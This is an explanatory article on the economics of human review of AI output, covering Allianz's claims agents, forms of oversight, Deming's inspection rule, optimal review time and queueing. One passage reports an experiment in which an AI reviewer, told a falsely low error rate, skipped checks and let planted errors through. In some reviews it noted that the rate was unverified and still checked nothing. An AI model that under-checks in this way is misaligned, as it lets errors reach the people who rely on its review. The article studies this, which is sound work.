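# Does human review of AI output pay for itself, or is it only a cost?

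## What does it mean to call human review an input or a cost?

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. Review costs money and delays the work, but it also catches some of the system's errors, which would cost money too. Some researchers who model the economics of AI treat review as an input to production that raises the value of what a firm sells. Others treat it as an expense that improves safety but slows the firm down. The difference matters because a firm has its own reasons to pay for an input, but tends to cut an expense unless something stops it.

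The insurer Allianz has a person sign off on some claims but not others. In July 2025 it launched Project Nemo in Australia, a system for small claims on food that spoiled during a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI programs share the work on each claim. One checks that the policy covers the loss, another confirms that there was a storm, a third looks for signs of fraud, and the last writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches that person in under five minutes. Customers who used to wait four days or more now wait a day or a few hours.

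Allianz often processes German pet insurance claims without human sign-off. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of pet claims had fully automated processing in 2025; when the system is uncertain, it routes the case to an employee. Under this selective review, people see only the outputs that some signal marks as risky. The same page emphasizes that the Australian system sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, but doesn't say whether a person still signs off every payment. Both pages report the time saved, but neither reports how many errors the claims handlers catch, which is needed to judge whether their review is worth its cost.

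### Agents and the forms of oversight

The programs in Project Nemo are AI agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as an AI model that "directs its own processes and tool use" as it works on a task. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent plans a step, carries it out, uses the result to adjust the plan, and repeats the cycle until it finishes or needs a person. To file the receipts from a business trip, for example, an agent would read each photo, sort the expense into a category and submit it through the company's own system. An agent's mistake may have already moved money out of an account before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until someone uses the answer.

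Human oversight is any arrangement by which people watch, check, approve or stop what an AI system does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define it similarly and treat the "human in the loop" as a common approach in which people take an active part in the system's operation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions or inspect the finished work, and that each role has its own delay and workload.

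Approval before action is the form closest to review in the strict sense. The agent prepares something, and a person must approve it before it takes effect, as with the Australian claims. Approval can cover a single action or a whole plan. Anthropic found that users who get dozens of approval requests sometimes stop paying attention to them, and it added a mode to its coding agent that has the user edit and approve the plan once, at the start.

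In live monitoring, a person watches the agent as it runs and can stop it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, combines monitoring with approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator's users confirm actions with real-world consequences, must actively supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and cannot get it to perform certain high-risk operations. Monitoring adds no delay unless the person steps in, but it takes up their attention throughout.

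Sampling outputs after they take effect is cheaper. The check comes too late to help the customers in the sample but may help later ones. Allianz does something related, using dashboards to compare the AI's outputs with the actual outcomes of claims. A later check cannot undo an irreversible action, though, and a request that reaches the person after the agent has acted only notifies them.

In practice people mix these forms. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found that developers also oversaw agents before they acted, by restricting what they could do and planning the task with them. The mix changes with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on Anthropic's usage data,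 describes experienced users approving fewer individual actions and interrupting more often when something looks wrong. "More review" can therefore mean checking more outputs, spending longer on each, or intervening earlier, and a claim about whether review pays for itself needs to specify which.

### The two views

Suppose a firm can choose any amount of review, from none to a thorough check of every output. On the input view, the expected value of the firm's output, minus the cost of reviewing it, rises with review up to some level and then falls. On the cost view, every unit of review, including the first, lowers performance, and the firm gets only safety in return.

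On the input view, review improves performance only up to a point. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software that agents run, gives two reasons why performance then falls: excessive oversight uses up the efficiency that made delegation attractive, and reviewers do worse work when they have too many requests or too little time. On the cost view, the firm gives up performance for whatever safety it gets from review, though that safety may be worth the loss.

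Two recent formulas show the contrast. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) an agent works through a task in stages and a person inspects some of them. The schedule of inspections, S, has a total loss

J(S) = L(S) + Σ c(s),

where L(S) is the expected shortfall of the finished work from what the person wanted, and c(s) is the cost of inspecting stage s. An extra inspection adds to the second term and can reduce the first, so the best schedule is the one with the smallest sum. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes a score for personal AI agents in which human oversight appears once, as a penalty. The penalty depends on P, the human effort that the agent requires divided by the effort of doing the task with no agent. With delivered value held fixed, each unit of P lowers the score by a constant amount λ.

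The penalty makes sense when the quality of the work is "held fixed", because if two agents deliver equally good work, the one that needs less supervision is better. That comparison doesn't cover cases where the work is good because of the supervision. Both formulas penalize human effort, but only the inspection schedule also counts how much that effort improves the work.

Between these two views is review that catches real errors and saves the firm some money, yet costs more than it saves. Such review loses money, but it is not a pure cost. Review is a pure cost only when it adds expense or delay and no expected value that the firm can capture. A cheaper or better check could make review that already saves some money profitable, but it could not do the same for review that is a pure cost.

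### Where each view comes from

The cost view fits models of AI races, in which developers compete to build a powerful system first. These models concern the safety of the technology as a whole, and human review is at most one of the safety costs they cover. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the best-known of them, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a firm improves its chance of winning by cutting safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes the cost explicit: safe developers pay a fixed cost that others avoid, and they also advance more slowly. By November 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) called competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism.

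The tradeoff between safety and performance is an assumption of these models, and some of their builders relax it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who divide computing power between safety and performance, so a unit used for one is unavailable for the other. But they add a parameter for how much performance makes safety harder to achieve, and note that the tradeoff may be small or absent where only safe systems do well in the market. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that otherwise drove well but often crashed.

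The view of review as an input is older than AI. A manufacturer that inspects parts before shipping them counts inspection as part of the cost of making them, and expects to save on returns and repairs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this view to AI agents and call verification "a primary production technology", but they also expect that firms will often find it profitable to deploy agents without verification.

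In AI safety, an alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system behave as people intend, compared with an otherwise similar unaligned system. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post by the researcher Jan Leike, separates lost performance, development expense and delayed release. Human review imposes similar burdens on a firm, in wages and waiting, but these recur each time the firm uses a model, whereas developers bear alignment taxes mostly while building one.

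The tax can also be negative. Leike notes that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to unaligned models of similar size. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls such a benefit an "alignment subsidy", and *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that developers adopted training on human feedback largely because it made their products better. A commenter on that essay objected that this training combines helpfulness with harmlessness, and that the harmlessness part alone still imposes a tax, such as needless refusals. The objection also applies to review. A claims handler may save Allianz money by looking for overpayments but save it nothing by looking for customers whom the system has treated unfairly.

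### Gross and net performance

The two sides often measure different things. Gross performance is the speed and volume of output before anyone reviews it. Net performance is the value of that output after subtracting the time spent checking it, the work of redoing what failed and the harm from errors that got through. Review can only reduce gross performance, but it may raise or lower net performance. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers of agents largely judge success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter.

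Counting the time spent on review and rework can greatly change how much time AI appears to save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models of the time on professional tasks that took an expert 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 produced its drafts 90 times faster than that. An expert then needed 109 minutes to assess a draft, and judged it better than the human version 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task from scratch in the other 61% of cases, the speedup falls from 90 times to 1.12 times. The older GPT-4o produced drafts 327 times faster than the expert, but so few were good enough that working with it took longer than working alone. Across the four models compared, the faster a model produced drafts, the smaller its speedup after review and rework were included.

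These models are out of date, and a better model's drafts would need less redoing. The net figure also depends on its assumptions. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if every failed draft needed only a trivial fix, the speedup for GPT-5 could reach about 3.6, a ceiling set almost entirely by review time. But leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and the assumption that the expert never misses one, could make the figure too high.

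Lijo gives the example of two analysts who start with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst is 28 minutes faster, but on what Lijo calls the ledger view, comes out ahead only if correcting the two figures later takes less than 28 minutes.

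Lijo reworks an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that shows how time saved on a task can hide a loss. Management consultants were given a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task but produced about 25 more wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if each extra wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to deal with. Because the task was picked for its difficulty, the result cannot stand for ordinary consulting. *READY or Not* (2026) measures more than time in its tests of business agents, reporting the reliability, oversight burden and operating cost of the person and the agent together.

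Even after its benefits are counted, review can lose money as well as time if the AI rarely makes mistakes or its mistakes are cheap to fix. Measuring the net effect therefore doesn't automatically favor the view that review is an input.

### Four quantities and a sign

Whether review of a single output pays depends on four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Australian food claims |
|---|---|---|
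| p | Error rate: the share of AI outputs that contain a harmful error before review | How often the agents recommend the wrong decision |
| d | Detection rate: the share of those errors that a reviewer finds and corrects | How many of the wrong recommendations the claims handler puts right |
| L | Loss: what one escaped error costs the firm | Money paid out on a false claim, or a dispute after a wrong refusal |
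| c | Review cost: what it costs to review one output, including wages and waiting time | The handler's minutes, and whatever the delay costs Allianz |

An escaped error is one that takes effect after passing review or without being reviewed. A false rejection occurs when a reviewer wrongly changes or sends back a correct output, and it counts against review. Other authors use different letters. Lijo, for example, writes q for the error rate and c for the later cost of an escaped error, which is L here.

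Lijo's later cost may fall on anyone, but L includes only the part that falls on the firm. If Allianz's system wrongly refuses a claim for $250 of spoiled food and the customer gives up, the customer loses $250 and Allianz loses nothing, at least until the customer changes insurer. L excludes this harm to others unless a court, a regulator or the customer makes the firm pay for it.

Whether a firm reviews voluntarily depends more on whether review yields a net gain than on the size of that gain. If catching the errors is worth more to the firm than c, a firm that cares only about profit will review without any rule, and a rival that stops reviewing will lower its own profit. If it is worth less, review lasts only as long as a law or a customer demands it, or managers accept the loss. Leike suspects that even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market. Because L leaves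 out harm to others, review that loses the firm money can still benefit everyone else.

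## When does checking one AI output pay for itself?

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments. Four in a hundred payments contain a harmful error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and each one left uncorrected costs the firm $500. Reviewing a payment costs $8, and the reviewer corrects 70% of the errors. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any firm.

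Without review, the firm can expect to lose $20 per payment, which is 4% of $500. Review prevents 70% of that loss, or $14, and costs $8, so the firm comes out $6 ahead. In general, reviewing an output pays when

p × d × L > c.

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, c/(dL). Here it is 8/350, or about 2.3%. If the AI system improves until only 1% of its payments contain an error, a reviewer who is as good as before prevents an average of $3.50 in losses per payment. The review still costs $8, so the firm loses $4.50 on average for every payment it checks.

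### Deming's rule for factory parts

Factories face the same choice when they decide whether to test the parts they buy. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gives a rule for it in *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*. Testing a part on arrival costs k₁. If the factory installs an untested part that turns out to be defective, it spends k₂ on taking the finished product apart, repairing it and testing it again. It has to replace a defective part either way, so that expense doesn't affect the choice. If a fraction p of the parts are defective, testing saves an average of pk₂ per part and costs k₁. The factory should therefore test every part if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and none if p is smaller.

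This is the invoice firm's rule with a perfect inspector, where k₁ is c, k₂ is L, and d is 100%. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four assumptions behind it. The factory considers one kind of part at a time, tests every finished product before shipping, and has replacement parts available. A defective part always makes the product fail, and a good part never does. The same page illustrates the rule with a pack of cards in which clubs count as defects, so p is 25%. If a check costs $1 and a missed club costs $10, the break-even rate is 10%, which is below p, so players should check every card. If a check costs $2 and a missed club costs $5, the break-even rate is 40%, which is above p, so they should check none.

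In one of Deming's real cases, a television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought. About 1.5 in 10,000 were defective. A test cost 30 cents and replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing would have broken even at a defect rate of 1%, more than sixty times the actual rate. The manufacturer was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit. With 60 circuits in a set, the waste came to nearly 10% of the cost of making the set.

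A second case, from the Irving Trust Company in New York, is closer to AI review because it involves paperwork. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents, and correcting an error at a later stage cost $500, so the break-even rate was one error in 2,000 transactions. Staff made at least one error in 1,000, and Deming recommended checking everything. But he also says that a checker in such work may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best, which the calculation leaves out. If d is 50%, the break-even rate doubles to one in 1,000, so checking only just covers its cost if staff make errors at that rate.

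The assumption of a final test often fails for AI outputs, since a customer or supplier may be the first to notice a mistake. Deming thought the rule would still work if the factory knew what such failures cost. But the repair bill is only a small part of that cost. The rest is lost future business from the unhappy customer and everyone who hears the story, which Deming considered impossible to estimate. A firm that includes only the repair bill in L will review too little.

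### Why all or none?

It may seem prudent to review half of the payments when the case for review is uncertain. But if the firm reviews a randomly chosen share s of them, its expected cost per payment is

pL + s(c − pdL).

With the invoice firm's figures, this is $20 − $6s. The cost falls in a straight line from $20 with no review to $14 with full review, so reviewing half of the payments saves only half as much as reviewing all of them. At an error rate of 1%, the cost rises with review, from $5 to $9.50. Reviewing a random sample always costs more than the cheaper of full review and no review, unless those two cost the same.

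This holds when each output has the same chance of error, independently of the others, and the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each output. The firm then cannot do better by deciding after each result whether to check the next output, because past results contain no information about that output. The reviewer can make mistakes, as long as those are independent too.

The second condition fails if each additional review costs more than the last, for instance because reviewers tire or a queue builds up. Reviewing only some of the outputs may then be best.

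The first condition fails if the firm can tell risky outputs from safe ones. Suppose half of the payments involve unfamiliar suppliers and have an error rate of 7%, while the other half have a rate of 1%. The average is still 4%, and reviewing everything still gains $6 per payment. Reviewing only the payments to unfamiliar suppliers gains $16.50 per reviewed payment, or $8.25 averaged over all payments. The firm arrives at this selective review by applying the all-or-none rule to each group separately.

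It also fails if quality swings unpredictably between batches, which Deming calls a state of chaos. Sampling is useful then, because a bad sample suggests a bad batch. Deming recommends Joyce Orsini's rules for this situation. If a defect costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the factory tests 200 items from each batch and tests the rest only if it finds a defect. It tests everything if the ratio is higher and nothing if it is lower.

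The invoice firm's ratio is about 60, so the firm would take the sample. Orsini's rules are easy to follow but crude. Even if the error rate were a steady 1%, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would find at least one in a sample of 200 about three times out of four. The firm would then review the whole batch at a loss.

Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology for a manufacturer, says Deming's rule rests on the critical assumption that the factory monitors its process continuously and keeps out batches made while the process was out of control. Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases in which the rule called for full inspection and found that inspection had saved money. Deming hoped factories would improve until they could stop inspecting, but in several of these cases that had not happened after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

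### Reviewers who miss errors

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a review rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It allows for reviewers who miss errors. Lonkar starts from q, the probability that the software has read a field, such as the amount due, correctly. Accepting the field without review has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Review costs c and leaves a probability r that the field is still wrong, so its expected loss is c + rL. Review is therefore better when

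q < 1 − r − c/L.

Lonkar's inequality is the same condition as pdL > c. The chance of an error, 1 − q, is p. The errors that remain after review are the ones the reviewer missed, so r is p(1 − d). Substituting both into the inequality gives pd > c/L.

For the invoice firm, r is 1.2% and c/L is 1.6%, so review pays for itself if the chance that a payment is correct is below 97.2%. That chance is 96%, so review is worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 1%, r falls to 0.3% and the threshold rises to 98.1%. Review then no longer pays for itself, because 99% of payments are correct.

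Lonkar's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure any reviewers. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because errors have different consequences. A wrong letter in an item's description may cost $1 to correct. At a 4% error rate, an $8 review of that field would save less than three cents on average. If the software reads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, the firm may overpay by more than $11,000. A firm that sends every field below 95% confidence to a person will check too many descriptions and too few amounts.

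### False rejections

Suppose the reviewer also wrongly rejects 3% of the correct payments, and redoing each one costs $40. Write f for the share of correct outputs rejected and r for the cost of redoing one (Lonkar's r is no longer needed). Review now pays when

pdL > c + (1 − p)fr.

At a 4% error rate, false rejections cost about $1.15 per payment, so the gain from review falls from $6 to $4.85. The break-even error rate rises from about 2.3% to about 2.6%.

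That is a small change, but it grows with f. At a 4% error rate, a reviewer who sent back 16% of the correct payments would cancel the whole gain. As the AI improves, the benefit of review shrinks, but the cost of false rejections rises slightly because there are more correct outputs to reject.

Changing a correct payment into a wrong one is much worse, because the firm then loses $500 rather than $40. If reviewers did this to just 1% of the correct payments, it would cost $4.80 per payment and use up almost all of the remaining $4.85. A firm that counts only corrections will therefore overestimate what its reviewers add. Lonkar recommends that firms record the errors reviewers correct, the errors they accept, and how often they needlessly change correct output.

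Factory inspection can do damage too. In one of Deming's cases, a maker of hard disks spoiled 1% of its aluminum blanks while preparing and inspecting them. Deming notes that the break-even rate is then no longer simply k₁/k₂. Each blank cost $2, so spoilage added 2 cents per piece to the 7-cent cost of inspection. If only inspected blanks suffer this damage, the break-even rate rises from about 0.64% to 0.82%.

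### A chain of steps

An agent may take many steps to produce one output, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models this kind of production. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task lowers the value of all the others.

Suppose an agent closes a firm's monthly accounts in twenty steps and gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A person who checks each step and catches 70% of the errors raises the success rate per step to 99.4% and the chance that all twenty are right to about 89%. This takes twenty checks, and the alternative is to check only the finished accounts.

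| | Check every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the accounts are right | 89% | 90% |
| Loss prevented, if wrong accounts cost $500 | $109 | $116 |
| Cost, at $8 per check | $160 | $8 |
| Net effect per set of accounts | −$51 | +$108 |

Checking every step prevents a large loss but costs even more. It would beat no review at all only if wrong accounts cost the firm more than about $730. The single check prevents as much for a twentieth of the price. (Its slight lead in accuracy comes from assuming that a reviewer who notices that the accounts are wrong gets every error in them fixed.)

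Checking one step is worth more when the other steps are checked too. If nobody checks the other nineteen, checking the twentieth is worth $4.77, because there is a good chance that the accounts are wrong anyway. If someone checks the other nineteen, it is worth $6.24. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) makes the corresponding point that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. A firm that tests one checkpoint at a time may therefore underestimate the value of a full set, though at $8 per check even the full set loses money here.

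*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production around this difference in cost. A firm can give several consecutive steps to an AI system and have a worker verify only the last output. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again until it succeeds, so the expected checking time is the time for one check divided by the probability that the whole chain succeeds. For the twenty-step accounts, that averages about 1.5 checks, compared with more than 20 if the worker verified each step separately.

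In this model, giving the AI a step that people do better can save time. In one example with three steps, the first takes a person 25 units of time, and the AI gets it right 95% of the time. The second takes a person 6 units, and the AI gets it right only 30% of the time. The AI does the third well. If each step goes to whoever does it in less time, a person does the first two and the total is 35.4 units. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the total is only 15.6 units, even though the chain fails about three times out of four.

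A check that isn't worthwhile for one step can also become worthwhile when it covers two. Demirer and colleagues describe two steps that each take a person 8 units. The AI gets each right 70% of the time, and a check takes 6 units. Using the AI for just one step takes 8.6 units, slightly more than doing the step by hand. Using it for both steps in a row, with one check at the end, takes 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand.

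These results rest on the generous assumptions that the worker doing the final check always recognizes a wrong result, takes no longer to verify a long chain than a short one, and can have the AI repeat the work for free. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tends to carry out consecutive steps in real workflows, as the model predicts, but their data don't show where people check the results.

Deming gives two reasons why late checks can be expensive. By the time an office error has passed through several stages, correcting it can cost 20, 50 or 100 times as much as catching it at the start. And the more parts a product has, the harder it is to tell which one made it fail. With an AI agent, there is a third problem: a late check can't undo an early step that is irreversible, such as sending a payment.

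Errors may also be harder to spot in finished work. If checking a single step of the accounts cost only $1, checking all twenty steps would be worth $89 after costs. A single $8 check at the end would still be worth more, but only if it caught more than about 59% of the faulty accounts.

A firm can check some of an AI agent's steps and leave the rest to a final check. Deming's rule for products with many parts is to inspect each part whose error rate, multiplied by the cost of a failed product, exceeds the cost of inspecting it. The equivalent for an agent is to check the steps that fail most often or can't be undone.

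### Large losses, correlated errors and unknown error rates

Expected loss is an average, and rare disasters can make up much of it. Suppose that, besides ordinary errors, one payment in 100,000 contains an error that costs the invoice firm $1 million. This adds $10 to the expected loss per payment. A reviewer who catches 70% of such errors saves $7 per payment. If the rate of ordinary errors is 1%, that turns review from a loss of $4.50 per payment into a gain of $2.50. But the firm could easily miss this, because there is about a 90% chance that its last 10,000 payments include no such disaster. Under the rule, one loss of $1 million also counts the same as 2,000 losses of $500, although only the single large loss might bankrupt the firm.

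Lonkar would let software process documents without review only if its error rates on amounts, account identifiers and other critical fields each stay below a fixed maximum, because software with a high average score can still do badly on the measure that matters most. These limits protect against disastrous errors only in the fields that someone has listed.

Correlated errors can make review worth more than pdL. If the AI misreads one supplier's invoice layout, it may get every payment to that supplier wrong. Once a reviewer finds one of those errors, the firm can find the others. In a chain, correlation can make review worth less. If the twenty steps of the accounts always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 98% of the time instead of 67%, and the final check would prevent a loss of $7 rather than $116.

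The reviewer's errors may also be correlated with the AI's, which lowers d. For critical office work, Deming recommended having two people do the same calculation separately and comparing their answers by machine, since they would rarely arrive at the same wrong figure. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first doesn't have that independence.

Finally, the firm has to find out what p is, and an automated checker's scores aren't enough. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) models an organization in which software scores each AI answer, releases it if the score is high enough, and otherwise lets the AI try again a limited number of times before a person takes over. Lowering the threshold or allowing more attempts can increase the share of work completed without a person, but neither guarantees better answers. The paper therefore relies on experts' judgments of the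 answers themselves.

A firm that already reviews its outputs doesn't need to know p and d separately. It can measure their product, pd, which is the share of outputs in which reviewers find a real error. If we ignore false rejections, review pays for itself at the invoice firm when reviewers find real errors in more than 1.6% of payments.

But a short run without errors proves little. Lonkar gives the standard formula, by which a firm that finds no errors in n independent checks can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The invoice firm would need 186 reviews in a row without finding an error, costing almost $1,500, to be 95% confident that the rate at which reviewers find errors is below 1.6%. It would need 2,995 to show that a rate is below 0.1%. In either case it would need more if many of the invoices came from the same supplier, because the checks would not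 be independent.

Once the firm stops reviewing, it also stops learning whether p has changed, such as after a model update. Deming warned that deciding not to inspect is no excuse for ignorance, and wanted factories to keep looking at some incoming material. Near the break-even rate, where inspecting everything costs about the same as inspecting nothing, he would inspect everything because that gathers information fastest.

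## How much review is best when effort and waiting time count?

The rule for a single output assumes a fixed amount of review, which at the invoice firm costs $8 and catches 70% of the errors. But a reviewer can spend one minute on a payment or twenty. A reviewer who spends longer catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, because the longer they have looked without finding an error, the less likely the payment is to contain one.

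Suppose an error survives r hours of review with probability e^(−kr). (In this section r is time, not the cost of redoing a payment.) The number k measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. If k is 10 per hour, finding an error takes six minutes on average, and about half of the errors survive four minutes of review. If reviewer time costs w per hour, the expected cost of one output is

wr + pLe^(−kr).

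The first term is the reviewer's time, and the second is the expected loss from errors that escape. Further review costs w per hour and reduces the expected loss at a rate of kpLe^(−kr) per hour. The reviewer should stop when these two rates are equal, which happens at

r = (1/k) ln(kpL/w).

If kpL is no larger than w, the best review time is zero, because even the first minute costs at least as much as it saves.

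Suppose that reviewer time at the invoice firm costs $100 per hour, that k is 10, and that an escaped error still costs $500.

| Error rate before review | Best review time | Errors caught | Cost of review | Loss from escaped errors | Gain over no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8.3 minutes | 75% | $13.86 | $10 | $16.14 |
| 4% | 4.2 minutes | 50% | $6.93 | $10 | $3.07 |
| 3% | 2.4 minutes | 33% | $4.05 | $10 | $0.95 |
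| 2% | none | 0% | $0 | $10 | $0 |

Whether review saves money can depend on how long each check takes. This reviewer needs about seven minutes, at a cost of $12, to catch 70% of the errors. At an error rate of 3%, that check saves only $10.50. A firm that tried only the seven-minute check would conclude that review loses money, although a check of two and a half minutes would save slightly more than it costs.

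On the cost view, even the first unit of review lowers performance. In this model that is true whenever kpL is below w, so the cost view describes a special case in which the best amount of review is zero. A firm can reach that point as its AI improves. It should review for about 18 seconds at an error rate of 2.1% and not at all at 1.9%, though the two situations hardly differ. Review is purely a cost only if kpL is zero, which means that the AI makes no errors, the reviewer cannot find them, or the firm loses nothing from them.

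The best amount of review can be zero because the first minute costs something. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) assumes instead that the cost of verification grows with the square of its amount. The first small amount is then almost free, so owners always verify a little as long as their AI system is diverting anything from them. With human review, the start is more likely to cost more than the formula assumes. If a reviewer needs two minutes to open a payment and find the matching invoice, that adds $3.33 before the search for errors begins. At a 4% error rate, this exceeds the $3.07 gain from review, so the firm should not review at all.

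Correcting an error takes time too. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how hard to verify the result, and who redoes the task after finding an error. Catching an error therefore saves only L minus the cost of the repair. If a repair costs the invoice firm $100, each error caught saves $400, and the best review time at a 4% error rate falls from 4.2 minutes to 2.8.

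### How checking should respond to a better AI

Lijo derives the same formula in minutes instead of dollars. The formula comes from the search theory that Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, in which searchers look only where the target is likely enough to be. Because the formula contains a logarithm, each halving of the error rate shortens the best review time by the same amount. For the invoice firm, that is 4.2 minutes, whether the rate falls from 16% to 8% or from 8% to 4%.

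In every row of the table, escaped errors cost $10 per payment. As long as the firm reviews at all, the best escape rate is w/(kL), or 2%, however good the AI is. If the AI's error rate falls from 8% to 4%, the firm halves its review time and its suppliers see as many mistakes as before. They see fewer only once the AI's error rate falls below 2%. Making errors easier to find would help suppliers before then. If a screen that shows each invoice beside its payment doubled k to 20, the best escape rate would fall to 1%.

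Whether the best escape rate stays constant as the AI improves depends on the shape of the detection curve. It did not stay constant when Lijo assumed that errors get easier or harder to find as a review goes on.

The reviewer also has to know the error rate. If it is 8% and the reviewer believes it is 4%, the review is too short and costs the firm $3.07 more per payment than the best one. If the reviewer believes it is 16%, the review is too long, but costs only $1.93 more. This gap widens as the reviewer's estimate gets further off. Lijo gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average. Believing that the AI errs ten times less often than it does makes the work look about 12 minutes faster, but adds 33.5 minutes per task once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Believing that it errs ten times more often adds seven minutes.

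Lijo tested some of this in an experiment of 540 sessions with AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received briefs with nine figures from company filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error that got through as ten hours. Checking all nine figures took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

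When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the theory predicts. But it mostly switched from checking nothing to checking everything. At a rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% and above, in all of them. Only 4% of the reviews were partial checks, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. Ignoring partial checks did little harm in this task.

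In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so errors got through only because it checked too little. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

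In the experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, made no errors in the 140 briefs it wrote without a planted error. A reviewer who didn't know about this record checked every line of 20 briefs and corrected none. Drafting with the cheaper model and then reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

### Waiting in line

So far, each hour of review has had a fixed cost. But reviewers usually have other work waiting, so an hour spent on one task delays the rest. An error they miss may also come back to them as rework, causing further delays. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the mathematics of waiting lines to study both effects.

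In the model, tasks arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, and a team deals with them one at a time. The team can do a task by hand or start from an AI draft, which takes no human time to produce. The team spends r hours reviewing each AI-drafted task, and R more hours on rework if an error escapes. The chance of an escaped error falls exponentially with r, as above, though the model allows for errors that no amount of review will find.

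Write T for the human hours that a task needs in total and E[T] for its average, and suppose the team supplies one hour of work per hour. A new task first waits for the job in progress. The team is busy for a share λE[T] of the time, and the job in progress has E[T²]/(2E[T]) hours left on average, so this part of the wait averages λE[T²]/2. The new task then waits for the tasks ahead of it in line, which adds λE[T] times the average wait, W. Solving for W gives

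W = λE[T²] / (2(1 − λE[T])).

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, from the 1930s. If the team supplies C hours of work per hour, the denominator is 2C(C − λE[T]). The wait grows without limit as the team approaches full capacity. It also depends on the square of T, so one ten-hour job adds as much to E[T²] as a hundred one-hour jobs.

Suppose 0.8 tasks arrive per hour and each takes exactly one hour by hand. The average wait is 0.8/(2 × 0.2), or two hours. Then suppose the team uses AI drafts, reviews each for 0.2 hours (12 minutes), and has a 5% chance per task of letting through an error that takes ten hours to repair. The average work per task falls from one hour to 0.7, but the average squared work time, E[T²], rises from 1 to 5.24, and the average wait rises to about 4.8 hours.

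The team saves time on most tasks, but the few repairs take up about 71% of its working hours. A new task that finds the team busy will therefore usually find it in the middle of a long repair. Bartolucci and Vivo call this combination of less work per task and longer waits the "variance wedge". AI drafts shorten the wait only if

E[T²]/(1 − λE[T])

is smaller with AI than without it. Here it is 11.9 with AI and 5 without.

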